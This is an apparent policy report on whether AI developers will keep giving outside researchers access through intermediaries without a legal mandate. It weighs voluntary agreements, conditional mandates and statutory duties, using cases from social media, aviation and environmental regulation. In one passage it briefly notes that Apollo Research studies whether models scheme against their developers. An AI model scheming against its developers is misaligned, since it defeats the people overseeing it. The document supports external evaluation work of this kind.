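# Whether AI developers will keep giving researchers access through intermediaries without a legal mandate

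## What access intermediaries do and where a developer can stop them

An access intermediary is an organisation that stands between a technology company and the outside researchers who want to study its products. It may vet the researchers, arrange or host their access, or check their results before publication. Academics began doing this work for social media companies in the late 2010s. The practice is newer in artificial intelligence, where it mostly depends on agreements that developers sign voluntarily. It is unclear whether developers will keep signing and honouring these agreements where no statute requires them to.

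### Why a closed model needs its developer's consent

A language model is essentially a very large file of numbers, called weights, that a developer produces by training. Some developers publish this file, so anyone can run the model, alter it or study its internals without permission. Others keep the file private. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), by Miles Brundage and colleagues, defines a closed model as one that outsiders can reach only through an API (a channel by which one program sends requests to another) or similar means.

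Anyone with an account can send prompts and read the answers, which is enough for plenty of useful research. But the developer writes and enforces the terms of service that govern this access. *External researcher access to closed foundation models* (Harrington and Vermeulen, 2024) looked at six developers and found that researchers who tested models for flaws risked losing their accounts, and that few of the companies had an adequate appeals process.

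Deeper study requires more access than an ordinary account provides. In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) sort access into three grades. Black-box access lets a researcher query the model and read its outputs. Grey-box access adds a partial view of the internals, such as the probabilities the model assigns to each possible next word. White-box access lets the researcher inspect the whole system and train it further. An ordinary customer gets black-box access and, from some developers, a little grey-box access. Only the developer can grant the rest. Bucknall and Trager (2023) interviewed AI researchers for *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models* and found that some had dropped whole lines of work because they could not access suitable models.

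Developers have reason to be cautious about giving outside evaluators access to their models. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a project that Google supported, lists seven security risks of doing so, including theft of the model, accidental exposure and compromised credentials. An intermediary can help manage these risks by screening applicants, so that the developer doesn't have to vet each one, and by confining their work to a secure computing environment. It can also protect the people whose data the researchers analyse by checking results for anything that would identify them.

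An intermediary also puts distance between the developer and its examiners. A developer that picks its own examiners can favour questions that suit it. Harrington and Vermeulen point out that OpenAI acknowledged its choice of outside testers for GPT-4 was biased towards English-speaking academics in the United States, Canada and Britain. They also cite Shayne Longpre and colleagues, who reported a "strong impression" that knowing OpenAI employees helped people get into the company's programmes.

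### Four kinds of intermediary, and which of them are brokers

A data archive, such as the Social Media Archive (SOMAR) at the University of Michigan, hosts a company's data and lets approved researchers analyse it. When Meta opened its Content Library, a searchable collection of public Facebook and Instagram posts, all applications went to ICPSR, the Michigan consortium that runs SOMAR, according to the Institute for Social Research's *ICPSR to facilitate researcher access to Meta's API Products* (2023). For its most sensitive data, SOMAR requires a lead researcher with a doctorate or similar degree, at a university or a not-for-profit research body. The data stay inside a virtual enclave, and staff check all output for disclosure risk before it leaves, according to ICPSR's *The Research Lifecycle at SOMAR*. SOMAR holds some collections itself, such as a study of Facebook and Instagram in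 the 2020 US election, while the Content Library reaches it through Meta's API. A company would presumably find it harder to take back a deposited dataset than to switch off a live feed, and access to a closed model is much more like the feed.

King and Persily (2019) proposed the academic commission in *A New Model for Industry–Academic Partnerships* because employees and consultants who see a firm's data cannot publish freely, and outside academics who can publish freely do not see the data. Their organisation, Social Science One, split access and publication between two groups, with Facebook as its first partner. Senior scholars on a commission sign confidentiality agreements, see whatever they need inside the company and give up the right to publish from it without approval. They then choose outside academics, who receive a narrower set of data and can publish without the company's approval.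 The company has a say in who chairs the commission and which general topic it covers, and it can block a project that would break the law, violate privacy or harm the company's competitive position. If the company breaks the agreement, the commission must say so publicly, but the design includes no stronger sanction. Levi and Rajala (2020), in *Alternatives to Social Science One*, thought the model reasonable for highly sensitive data about individuals but perhaps a poor fit for other kinds of data.

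Governments have set up their own testing institutes. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) signed agreements in May 2026 to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, according to *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, an announcement from its parent agency, NIST. Developers often give CAISI versions of their models with safeguards reduced or removed. Evaluators from other parts of government may take part in the tests.

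Finally, some outside organisations use the access themselves. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates the most capable models, has had a team with employee-like access at the developer Anthropic since October 2026. Outside organisations that work inside a developer like this, with access to some internal systems and staff, are called embedded evaluators. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic reasons that it cannot publish everything relevant to its safety work, but can let outsiders see the material and report their conclusions.

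Only some of these bodies are brokers, meaning that they pass access on to other researchers instead of using it only for their own studies. SOMAR and Social Science One broker access to social media data, while CAISI and METR use their privileged access to AI models only for their own work. AI does have some brokers, but the access they offer is more limited. *After the Award* (Lavinda, 2026) examined ten access programmes for academics and nonprofits, and in three of them a university or consortium handed out credits, including credits for Anthropic's Claude models at the University of Toronto. Such credits pay for computing or ordinary use of a model, but not for access to its internals.

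### A worked example: OpenMined and the owner's veto

OpenMined is a nonprofit that builds software for studying data and models that their owners will not hand over. Beers and Toner (2025), in *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies*, describe its basic workflow. A researcher proposes a question from a distance, the owner approves it, and the researcher receives the answer and learns nothing else about the system. In 2023 the French video platform Dailymotion tried this out on its recommendation algorithm:

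1. Dailymotion loaded its data onto a secure server. The data linked each video's title, tags and other details to how strongly the algorithm recommended it.
2. It gave the researchers mock data, so that they could write their code without seeing the real records.
3. The researchers proposed a question, whether the algorithm amplified suggestive videos, and sent Dailymotion their code with an explanation of exactly how they would investigate it.
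4. Dailymotion reviewed the proposal and allowed the code to run on the real data.
5. The researchers got their result: the algorithm did not disproportionately amplify highly suggestive videos.

Because the researchers never saw the underlying data, the two sides avoided the extensive legal review that such projects usually need. But if Dailymotion had refused at the fourth step, the study would have ended. Beers and Toner note that in every deployment up to the time of writing, OpenMined's workflow gave owners the right to approve or deny all research questions. The Dailymotion result was favorable to the company, so the pilot provides little evidence of how an owner would treat a question with a less favorable answer.

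A later trial with Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute (since renamed the AI Security Institute) dealt with a harder problem, in which each side has a secret. The developer wants to hide its weights, and the government wants to hide its test questions, which might concern biological weapons. OpenMined put public stand-ins for both in a secure enclave, a sealed computing environment that can certify which code it has run. The stand-ins were the old model GPT-2 and an open set of biology questions, and the evaluation took under two hours after setup. Each side could still approve or deny every computation. Charnock and colleagues think such tools must become more efficient and less burdensome before anyone can rely on them at scale. Even if they do, the software removes an owner's reasons for refusing but not the power to refuse. Beers and Toner reach a similar conclusion and suggest legislation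 as a backstop for important projects that owners decline.

### Where a developer can end or thin access

A developer can stop a study outright by vetoing it, but access can also erode less visibly, through closure, narrower scope, delay, higher prices or tighter limits on publication. This erosion can start at any of seven points, the first of which is the decision to join at all. Harrington and Vermeulen reported in 2024 that the UK institute had been unable to get models before release, in breach of voluntary commitments.

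A developer that does join still decides how much access to give. Until recently, outside testers often saw only the final version of a model, shortly before its release, according to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). Apollo, which studies whether models scheme against their developers, argues that such testing misses dangers that arise while a company is still training a model or using it internally. A developer may also agree to less access in a contract than it promised in public. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed OpenAI's agreements with four assessors but argued that the agreements fell short of the employee-level access its chief executive had pledged.

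A developer can also stop access when individual projects come up for approval. Harrington and Vermeulen discuss a proposal in which an independent board would recommend projects and the developer could reject them. A company may also replace the body that decides who can study its platforms, as Meta did in December 2025. It moved the vetting of Content Library applicants from Michigan to CASD, a secure data centre in France, and began taking applications through its own portal (Meta, 2025). Meta says that review stayed independent, and nothing suggests that the Michigan team had displeased the company.

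Fees can reduce access even when no one intends them to. Since March 2026 SOMAR has charged $371 a month for its enclave, plus $1,000 to set up a new user, which comes to $5,452 for a newcomer's first year. The fees cover the archive's computing and staff. Meta's *Frequently asked questions* promises free use of Meta's own research environment, so a researcher with a small budget has good reason to work there instead of in the archive's enclave.

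Giving researchers access takes staff time, which is easy to overlook. Someone at the developer has to set up accounts, negotiate terms and answer questions, and Charnock and colleagues warn that the people with the right experience may not have time. Outside evaluators typically get days with a model; Apollo and the UK institute, for example, had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. If a developer assigns too few people to this work, requests queue up, and a long enough wait has much the same effect as a refusal.

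Developers can also delay, redact or block what researchers publish. Anthropic can require METR to redact certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Some redaction is reasonable, since a report might otherwise help an attacker, but outsiders cannot easily tell whether a developer redacted a finding for security or to avoid embarrassment. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a partial remedy, OpenAI's agreement that Apollo may publicly explain the conditions and limitations of its work there.

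Finally, a developer can let an access arrangement lapse without breaking a promise if the arrangement has a fixed term or no stated duration. Apollo's pilot runs for four months, and in six of the ten programmes that Lavinda examined, the public terms gave no duration.

### Four tests of lasting participation

A developer can formally remain in a programme while reducing access at any of these points, so the number of signed agreements is a poor measure of whether access lasts. A better measure is whether participation continues under four kinds of strain without being seriously weakened.

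The most direct strain on voluntary access is an unflattering finding. King and Persily accepted that research would sometimes produce bad news for the company, and that few companies would help with research designed solely to evaluate their own actions. The second strain is a change of leadership, because a new chief executive can choose not to honour a predecessor's public pledge.

Participation must also continue when it requires more money, security work or staff time. The fourth strain is pressure from competitors. Charnock and colleagues note that longer evaluations can interfere with release schedules. A rival that skips them may reach the market first. An arrangement that has faced none of these strains is still untested, and the embedded evaluations at Anthropic and OpenAI were only weeks old in early December 2026.

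### Three options

Under voluntary participation, a developer chooses to work with an intermediary and can leave, or narrow the access it gives, without breaking a statute. Contracts, public promises and concern for its reputation may still keep it from doing either.

A conditional mandate is a legal duty to give access. It takes effect only if a developer refuses to take part or withdraws.

Under a statutory duty to supply a designated broker, a law or regulator names the broker, and the developers the law covers must give it access whether or not they have volunteered.

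## The case for leaving participation voluntary

American officials make the loudest case for voluntarism, although they are arguing mainly against government approval of new models, not about researcher access. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on AI companies to improve their models more slowly. David Sacks, co-chair of President Trump's council of science and technology advisers, replied that they were free to do so. According to The Next Web's *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (2026), he argued that product liability and market pressure already constrain the companies. Marshall (2026), in *AI Frontier Labs and the Loving Hand of Product Liability*, quotes the central line of Sacks's post: "Stop pretending you need a regulatory approval process that supersedes product liability." Marshall, who is no ally of Sacks, agrees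 that liability is a key issue.

Sacks also warned in June that an "FDA for AI" could cause the United States to lose its lead over China, which he estimated at six to nine months, according to Fox Business' *Ex-White House 'AI czar' warns US could lose AI race to China*. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, took a similar position that month, asking Congress to spend more on testing AI but not to require government approval before a release, as The Next Web's *Sam Altman tells Congress to fund AI testing* reports.

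A duty to admit researchers need not delay any release, so these objections do not directly apply to it. Even Sacks told Bloomberg that setting some transparency and audit standards would be a good idea if the auditors were truly independent of the AI companies, according to 凤凰网科技's *白宫科技顾问抨击美AI巨头* (2026). The better arguments for voluntary access concern how a law would affect the access itself.

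### Whether trust opens more doors than a statute

A statute has to define in advance what a developer must hand over, and a reluctant developer will supply only that, while one that trusts outside researchers can offer more. Anthropic's arrangement with METR is the best example in AI. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* describes the evaluators' role as checking whether the company follows its own safety practices, reporting incidents, and examining how it trains models as well as the finished product. Legislators would struggle to list the documents, meetings and internal tools that would provide equivalent access. Evaluators who sit near the staff can also learn which questions are worth asking.

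Anthropic doesn't conclude from this that access should stay voluntary, and in the same essay Amodei calls on governments to require other leading companies to match the commitment. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) also includes embedded evaluators among its five principles for legislation. His precedent is banking, where supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's employees. Karpf objects in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that bank supervisors are effective only because serious government penalties back them.

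If Karpf is right, bank supervisors get deep access through compulsion, so deep access doesn't depend on goodwill alone. But bank supervisors act for a regulator, so banking is a stronger precedent for official examiners than for a broker that serves academics. A fair test would compare the access one developer gives under contract with the access it gives under a legal duty, in each case after the outsiders have published something embarrassing. METR's access at Anthropic is too new to provide even half of that comparison.

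### Whether compulsion makes companies less candid

Supporters of voluntary access also fear that people compelled to disclose information will share only what the law requires. Aviation is a good test of this, because regulators there have run both voluntary and mandatory reporting schemes for decades.

Before August 2001, Danish pilots could report safety problems voluntarily, but the press could obtain the reports and prosecutors could use them. Parliament then made reporting compulsory, made it illegal for the authorities to disclose reports, and barred prosecuting people for what they had reported. Over the next two years, reports of flight occurrences rose by more than 75 per cent, according to *Implementation of a Mandatory, Confidential and Non-Punitive Reporting System for Civil Aviation* (2003), a paper Denmark presented to ICAO. The aviation authority also began to receive many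 air traffic reports of a kind that nobody had filed before.

Denmark changed three things at once, so we cannot isolate the effect of compulsion from the increase. The increase does show that a legal duty need not stop people from reporting. Other evidence suggests that punishment and exposure are the main reasons people stay silent. Dekker and Laursen write that reporting to confidential schemes dropped dramatically or stopped when court proceedings threatened to expose the people who had reported. The hospital evidence against mandatory schemes is also consistent with this explanation. *Duke Surgery Patient Safety* attributes "grave underreporting" to systems that are both mandatory and non-anonymous, on the grounds that they let hospitals blame individuals.

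Voluntary schemes have their own gaps. *The FlightFinder Occurrence Corpus* (2026) cites a study by Gao and colleagues that found past accidents helped predict later voluntary reporting in US commercial aviation. If people report more readily after an accident, a voluntary scheme may be least informative beforehand, when reports could still help prevent one.

This evidence applies only partly to AI developers. Most of it concerns individuals, who fear for their jobs or licences, while a company must also consider investors, competitors and potential plaintiffs. The closest parallel is a US programme that lets airlines avoid civil penalties for violations that they report and correct. The programme gave the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) information it might not otherwise have had. But lenient treatment can also produce disclosure without improvement. *FAA's Oversight of the Voluntary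 Disclosure Reporting Program* (2014) describes a serious abuse in which the FAA had let a major airline disclose violations repeatedly without making sure that it had fixed the underlying problem.

The parallel also exposes a weakness in Sacks's position. The FAA can offer airlines relief from penalties because a law imposes those penalties. If lawsuits are the main check on AI developers, a researcher who documents a flaw may be producing evidence for a plaintiff, which gives the developer a reason not to invite the researcher. *Beyond Training* (2026) summarises the work of the legal scholar Chatzipanagiotis, who recommends separating incident reporting from liability in AI, as aviation does. Denmark needed an act of parliament to provide that kind of protection.

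The candour argument is still important in a narrower form. A law can compel a developer to open a system that outsiders know about, but it can't easily make an engineer mention an experiment that nobody thought to ask about. Surveys of evaluators who have worked under both voluntary and mandatory access could show how much they learned from such unprompted remarks.

### Whether the methods are too young for a statute

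Researchers are still working out how to test advanced models, and a law that fixes today's methods could oblige companies to run obsolete tests for years. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right*, from September 2026, favours careful policy on outside assessment but warns that a badly designed system could miss the most consequential risks or protect companies more than people. Its example is a 2021 New York City law requiring audits of AI hiring tools, which appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much. President Trump has made a cruder version of the point. Shortly after six companies signed a White House accord with no announced means of enforcement, he said that it was very hard for outsiders to get into such complex models, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

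Voluntary terms are easier to revise. In May 2026 the White House had prepared an executive order under which companies could submit their most advanced models for government testing up to 90 days before release. Anthropic and OpenAI had indicated their support, but Trump held the order back after Sacks, Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg led a last-minute push against it, according to Fortune's *Tech billionaires convince Trump to back off AI executive order* (2026). Officials revised the scheme within weeks, and the version Trump signed on 2 June cut the maximum testing time to 30 days. Sacks called the change a "game changer" because it let companies comply without delaying new models, according to MLex's *White House advisor Sacks calls 30-day review period 'game changer'* (2026).

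New York's law prescribes an audit, and the choice of audit can go out of date. The best reply to this concern is that a law could instead require a developer to admit qualified researchers and let them choose their own methods. Such a law would still have to define the kinds of access, and a definition based on today's chatbots might fit later systems badly. The argument that a mandate would become outdated would be stronger if researchers with a legal right of access kept having to ask legislators for amendments before they could use new techniques. It would be much weaker if a regulator could update the technical terms without a new statute.

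### What a developer gains

A developer may keep granting access because access benefits it. Outside researchers find faults before customers do, and their presence makes the company's safety claims easier to believe. Amodei writes that recruits also put pressure on other firms. When candidates choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then "almost without fail" become more interested in the practice. He calls this a "Race to the Top". The mechanism is plausible, but the evidence for it is his own account, and he heads a company that benefits from the story.

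US airlines provide better evidence that voluntary participation can spread. The FAA's *Voluntary Safety Programs* (2011) covered 94 carriers, of which 64 had joined at least one of four voluntary programmes. The most popular was the Aviation Safety Action Program (ASAP), in which employees report safety problems to a partnership of the airline, the FAA and usually a union. Asked about its benefits, carriers cited collecting data they could not otherwise obtain in 16 answers, identifying problems before they caused an accident in 15, and protection from enforcement in only nine. ASAP has since grown to 262 operators, according to the FAA's *Aviation Voluntary Reporting Programs*.

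The Aviation Safety Action Program also survived some prominent departures. AVweb's *Report Critiques FAA Oversight Of Aviation Safety Action Program* notes that American and Delta once withdrew over concerns that pilots faced punishment despite their voluntary disclosures. Both were on the FAA's 2011 list of participants. Companies that leave a voluntary program may therefore return, at least where the regulator and the unions still want them back.

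Small carriers were much less likely to take part. Only 16 of the 38 carriers with 15 or fewer aircraft had any voluntary programme, compared with 48 of the 56 larger ones. Carriers that stayed out of ASAP most often said they were too small or lacked resources, and only one answer cited the protection of data. Voluntary access to AI models might follow the same pattern, with rich developers taking part and small developers with capable models staying out. A subsidy might persuade more of these small developers to take part than a legal threat would.

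But ASAP reports are confidential, so an airline gets useful findings without much public embarrassment, whereas academic researchers want to publish theirs. *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025), a brief from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), says that few AI companies let outside experts test their systems, for fear of exposing flaws. The airline record is therefore better evidence that developers will keep paying for private advice than that they will keep inviting public criticism.

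Lumen, a Harvard-based archive, is a closer match on publication. It collects demands to remove material from the internet and makes them available to researchers and the public. For about two decades, Google has sent Lumen copies of the demands it receives, though no law requires it to. Twitter did the same until 2023, the year after Elon Musk bought the company.

Google has probably kept sharing removal notices in large part because of what they contain. They mainly document the conduct of the people who want material removed, so they rarely embarrass Google. Google's search results also link to the archive to explain why a page is missing. Twitter had similar reasons to keep sharing notices, which suggests that its change of owner mattered more than any change in the archive's value. Lumen is the best example of long-term voluntary sharing, but companies only send it copies of documents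 they already hold. Access to a closed AI model costs more to provide, and the findings are about the company itself. A developer that kept providing such access for years, despite bad findings and a change of chief executive, would be much stronger evidence that voluntary access can last.

### Security and trade secrets

A developer that chooses which researchers get access can turn away anyone it distrusts. A legal duty to give access through an intermediary could remove that veto, and each additional researcher adds an account that an attacker could steal. Besides the model's weights, the developer also has to protect its training methods, which may be valuable to rivals. A researcher who learns them could later go to work for one. Requiring developers to share information might even reduce the amount available. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) cites the Biological Weapons Convention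 as a case where concern about revealing intellectual property led to under-reporting.

The risk comes from the access, though, whoever grants it. An evaluator whom a developer invites and gives employee-like access may see more secrets than an academic who uses a statutory right to send approved code to a sealed computing environment. The law could also let a developer object to a particular person or project on security grounds, while leaving the final decision to someone else. Some danger would remain, because an official could misjudge a threat that the developer's security staff understand better.

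The objection is weak for ordinary queries to a public model and strong for direct access to the weights. The most useful evidence would be a comparison of the number and severity of leaks under voluntary and compulsory access, with similar numbers of researchers doing similar work. A short record without leaks would not settle the question, because a single theft of a leading model's weights could matter more than years of minor incidents.

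### Protection for researchers nobody invited

A developer can support outside research without arranging special access or choosing the researchers. In March 2024, Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues proposed in *A safe harbor for AI evaluation and red teaming* that companies make two voluntary promises to people who test public models in good faith. Under the legal safe harbor, a company would promise not to sue them, for instance under US computer-fraud or copyright law. The technical safe harbor would protect their accounts from suspension. Both would apply only to researchers who obeyed the law and followed the company's vulnerability disclosure rules.

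Developers can keep these promises with little extra work because researchers use a service that already exists. It is harder to distinguish a researcher who tries to make a model produce dangerous instructions from a criminal who wants them. Longpre and colleagues suggest that independent third parties could help, either by reviewing applications in advance or by hearing appeals after a suspension. An access intermediary would then be useful even where a developer shares only its public product.

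Developers only partly adopted the proposed safe harbors. OpenAI responded to an early draft of the proposal by extending its existing safe harbor to "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research". Cohere, a smaller developer, allowed adversarial testing of its API but made no explicit legal promise. Meta and Anthropic reserved "final and sole discretion" to decide whether a security researcher had acted in good faith. In February 2025, almost a year after an open letter supporting the proposal, signed by more than 350 researchers and advocates, Stanford HAI reported that no major developer offered comprehensive protection. Safe harbors require far less of a company than employee-like access does, so the burden alone is a poor explanation for developers' reluctance. A company that makes both promises also gives up some control over who looks for flaws in its product.

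## The case for a legal duty that applies only to developers who stay out

The poor uptake of safe harbors illustrates a limit of voluntary schemes. *Beyond Training* describes industry self-regulation as a floor that binds only the companies that sign up to it, so a developer that declines the terms takes on no new obligation. A conditional mandate would attach a legal consequence to declining and leave cooperative developers under the agreements they had signed. The hope is that the duty would rarely take effect, because developers would know in advance the consequence of refusing.

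Governments have tried related arrangements in other fields, including Australia's news bargaining code and a US chemical testing programme. The theory comes from criminology, law and environmental economics.

### Persuasion first, penalties in reserve

Responsive regulation means that a regulator should begin with persuasion and get tougher only with companies that do not cooperate. The idea grew out of an old disagreement between scholars, most of whom thought companies obey the law only when doing so is profitable, and regulators, most of whom thought they could talk companies into complying. *Convergence in Models of Regulatory Strategy*, the criminologist Braithwaite's early statement of ideas he developed with the legal scholar Ian Ayres, argues that both groups are partly right. Executives want profits, but they also want to obey the law and behave responsibly, and which motive is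 strongest varies over time. Companies will sometimes exploit a regulator that only persuades, but a regulator that mostly punishes will lose the goodwill of people who meant to comply and will spend its money on court cases.

Scholz, in *Cooperation, Deterrence, and the Ecology of Regulatory Enforcement*, modelled enforcement as a game that firms and regulators play repeatedly. Either side can gain briefly by exploiting the other, but both do better over time if they cooperate. A good policy for the regulator is tit-for-tat: cooperate until the firm cheats, punish it promptly, and forgive it once it cooperates again. This works only with firms that care enough about future encounters to give up a short-term gain, so it might fail with a developer racing to release a model before its rivals.

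Braithwaite adds escalating penalties to tit-for-tat, and draws them as a pyramid because most cases should end at the bottom. In his example, a regulator starts with persuasion, then moves to a warning letter, a civil penalty and a criminal penalty, and takes away the company's licence only as a last resort. He draws a similar pyramid for whole industries, with self-regulation at the base and direct legal commands at the top. A conditional mandate combines elements of both pyramids, since it moves a single company from self-regulation to legal command.

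The intermediate steps matter because a very severe penalty can be useless on its own. A broadcasting regulator that can only take stations off the air will hardly ever do so, and the stations know this. An AI law would have the same weakness if its only response to a refusal were a ban on the developer's models.

The evidence for the theory is suggestive at best. Braithwaite describes a study that sorted 96 Australian regulatory agencies by how they enforced the law. One group of agencies had enormous powers and almost never used them, and a consumer group's lawyer called one agency's approach "regulation by raised eyebrows". But Braithwaite acknowledges that the data could not show whether these agencies achieved more than the others. An agency might also leave its powers unused because it is too close to the industry. *Consequences of tit-for-tat enforcement* (2019) adds the hypothesis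 that success depends on the regulator's ability to align the law and companies' own sense of right and wrong. A new AI regulator would have had little time to build that ability.

### A threatened law and a law already passed

Legislators can also influence companies by threatening to pass a law. Halfteck's *Legislative Threats* (2006) examines ten cases of such threats, open or implied. He argues that legislators can make a threat believable by committing themselves in advance, having a reputation for following through, or even being visibly angry.

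Halfteck nevertheless concludes that legislative threats do more harm than good in the long run, because a legislator can use one to change a company's behaviour without winning a majority, risking a presidential veto or giving the courts a statute to review. He proposes instead that legislatures pass a law with deferred implementation that takes effect only under certain conditions and eventually expires, which is close to a conditional mandate.

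An enacted law is also harder to take back than a threat to pass one. In early May 2026 the press reported that the Trump administration was considering a rule requiring some advanced models to get government clearance before release, according to K&L Gates' *How AI Governance Is Being Built in Real Time* (2026). Trump's executive order of 2 June expressly disclaimed any authority to create such a requirement, as Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses* (2026) notes. By September legislation looked more plausible again. OpenAI had backed parts of the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan federal bill that would require independent audits of the largest AI companies, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* (2026).

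These proposals concern clearance and audits, not access for researchers, but they show how much expectations of regulation can change within a few months. A developer deciding in May whether to sign a three-year access agreement could not have known what regulation to plan for. A conditional mandate would have given it a firmer basis for deciding, although a later Congress could still repeal the law.

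### Staying or leaving, in numbers

A simple model shows what the argument depends on. A developer gains B from taking part, for example through early warning of faults and greater public trust. In ordinary times it loses c, mostly in staff time and security work. The loss rises to C after researchers publish an unflattering finding. Suppose, for illustration, that B = 4, c = 2 and C = 10, in a unit that covers both money and reputation.

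If participation is voluntary, the developer stays when its gain is at least as large as its cost. In ordinary times, staying makes it better off by 2. After the unflattering finding, staying would make it worse off by C − B = 6, so it leaves.

Under a conditional mandate, a developer that leaves may come under a legal duty. Let p be the chance that this happens, and M the cost of the duty to the developer. The developer stays if the net cost of staying is no greater than the expected cost of leaving, or C − B ≤ p × M.

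A developer under a statutory duty cannot lawfully leave, but it can evade the duty. If q is the chance of a penalty and F is its size, the developer complies if C − B ≤ q × F.

Delay also matters because companies give less weight to later costs. In this example, each year of delay multiplies that weight by 0.7.

| Arrangement | Assumptions | Expected cost of refusing | What the developer does when taking part costs a net 6 |
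|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary participation | No legal consequence | 0 | Leaves |
| Conditional mandate | p = 0.2, M = 12 | 2.4 | Leaves |
| Conditional mandate | p = 0.7, M = 12 | 8.4 | Stays |
| Conditional mandate, one year late | p = 0.7, M = 12 | About 5.9 | Leaves, narrowly |
| Conditional mandate, three years late | p = 0.7, M = 12 | About 2.9 | Leaves |
| Statutory duty | q = 0.1, F = 40 | 4 | Evades |
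| Statutory duty | q = 0.3, F = 40 | 12 | Complies |

With these numbers, a conditional mandate works if the duty has at least a 50% chance of following and takes effect immediately. But when p is 0.7, a one-year delay is enough to make the developer stay out. A sincere threat could therefore have no effect if legislators would need two years to pass a law and another to set up a regulator. A statutory duty can also fail if regulators seldom impose the penalty. A developer is deterred less by a one in ten chance of paying a fine of 40 than by a burden of 12 that will probably follow.

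M also has to be large enough. In *Nonpoint pollution control*, Segerson and Wu (2006) modelled farmers whose runoff pollutes the same body of water. The regulator lets them try to meet a water-quality target voluntarily, and imposes a permanent tax if they miss it. If farmers owed no tax once the water met the target, each would do best to wait for the tax before cleaning up, because waiting saves one period's costs. To prevent this, the regulator can set the tax so that farmers who missed the target keep paying something even after they meet it. The present value of these extra payments must at least equal the cost the farmer saved by waiting.

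A duty that required only the access a developer could have given voluntarily would reward waiting in the same way. If a developer saves 6 by refusing for a year, the duty must impose a burden of at least 6 beyond the access. Spread over every later year and discounted at the same rate, that minimum comes to about 2.6 a year. The law could, for example, charge the developer for the intermediary's costs or require extra reports.

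Segerson and Wu also found that the threat has to be ongoing. If the regulator drops the threat after the farmers first meet the target, they have no reason to keep spending on clean water. This is a problem for Halfteck's proposal that the law should expire. Developers could cooperate until the expiry date and then leave, unless legislators renewed the law well in advance.

### How an agreement can last by requiring less

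The threat of a law may keep a developer in a scheme without securing much access. *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection* (Segerson and Miceli, 1997) models a regulator and a polluting firm that negotiate while a legislature may impose a law if the talks fail. With a single firm, there is always some agreement that benefits both sides. But how far the firm agrees to cut pollution depends on how likely the law is, and a weak threat can produce an agreement that requires very little. A stronger threat generally leads to larger cuts, and if the law is likely enough, the agreement may reach the best level for society.

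The same thing can happen in the model of the AI developer. When p is 0.2, the developer will not accept the net cost of 6 that full access brings after an unflattering finding. If the intermediary settles for narrower access, such a finding costs the developer 6.4 instead of 10. Its gain is still 4, so the net cost is 2.4, which it will accept, and it stays. When p is 0.7, the developer will tolerate a cost of up to 12.4, so it stays even with full access. An agreement may therefore last either because the threat is strong or because the intermediary has settled for narrower access.

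A developer may also sign an agreement that it does not intend to keep. Glachant (2004), in *Voluntary agreements under endogenous legislative threats and imperfect enforcement*, points out that almost all voluntary environmental agreements are not legally binding, so a regulator can respond to a broken one only by seeking a law. In his model, a polluter will sign any agreement, because signing delays the law. It complies only if that costs no more than the later law and the lobbying over it, discounted for the delay.

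If companies can easily lobby legislators to weaken a law, a voluntary agreement looks better by comparison, but companies also have less to fear from breaking it. Glachant concludes that governments should use voluntary agreements very selectively. A conditional mandate avoids part of this problem because the legislature settles the terms before any developer breaks its promise. It still fails if developers can avoid the duty just by signing.

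### What the numbers leave out

The model omits any harm to the developer's reputation from leaving. If a company withdraws just after researchers have criticised it, customers and officials may suspect that it has more to hide. If the model counted this harm as 6 or more, the developer would stay without any law. A legal threat could also damage the goodwill that the model includes in B. Braithwaite's account of mixed motives suggests that a company that takes part out of a sense of responsibility may resent a government that treats it as a likely offender.

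The model also has only one developer, and rivals' behaviour can change the result. Dawson and Segerson, in *Voluntary Agreements with Industries*, studied a tax that would fall on a whole industry if it missed an environmental target. Some firms had reason to cut pollution voluntarily while others left the work to them. Manzini (2000), in *A Bargaining Model of Voluntary Environmental Agreements*, found that when an industry negotiates as a group, the firm most hostile to environmental controls essentially determines the outcome.

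Both difficulties are easier to avoid in AI. An intermediary knows which developer turned it away, so the duty can fall on that developer alone, whereas regulators cannot readily tell which farm polluted a lake. Rivals would still affect C. If only one company admits researchers, they will publish faults only in its models, and customers may wrongly conclude that those models are worse. An unflattering finding would probably do less harm to a developer if all the leading developers faced the same scrutiny.

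The value of p is also not fixed, because companies can lobby against the duty or make small voluntary gestures that persuade officials to leave it unused. Finally, the model assumes that everyone agrees on whether a developer is taking part, but a developer and an intermediary could easily disagree when access has become slower or narrower but has not ended.

### Few AI proposals have a trigger

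Few AI proposals seem to attach a legal consequence to refusing to cooperate. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) is one of the closest. It suggests that governments could make the newest AI chips available only to developers that take part in a national oversight scheme, so that only those developers could train potentially risky models. However, the scheme concerns government oversight, not access for independent researchers. A government might also hesitate to deny chips to one of its own leading companies because the consequence is so severe, much as a broadcasting regulator hesitates to close a station.

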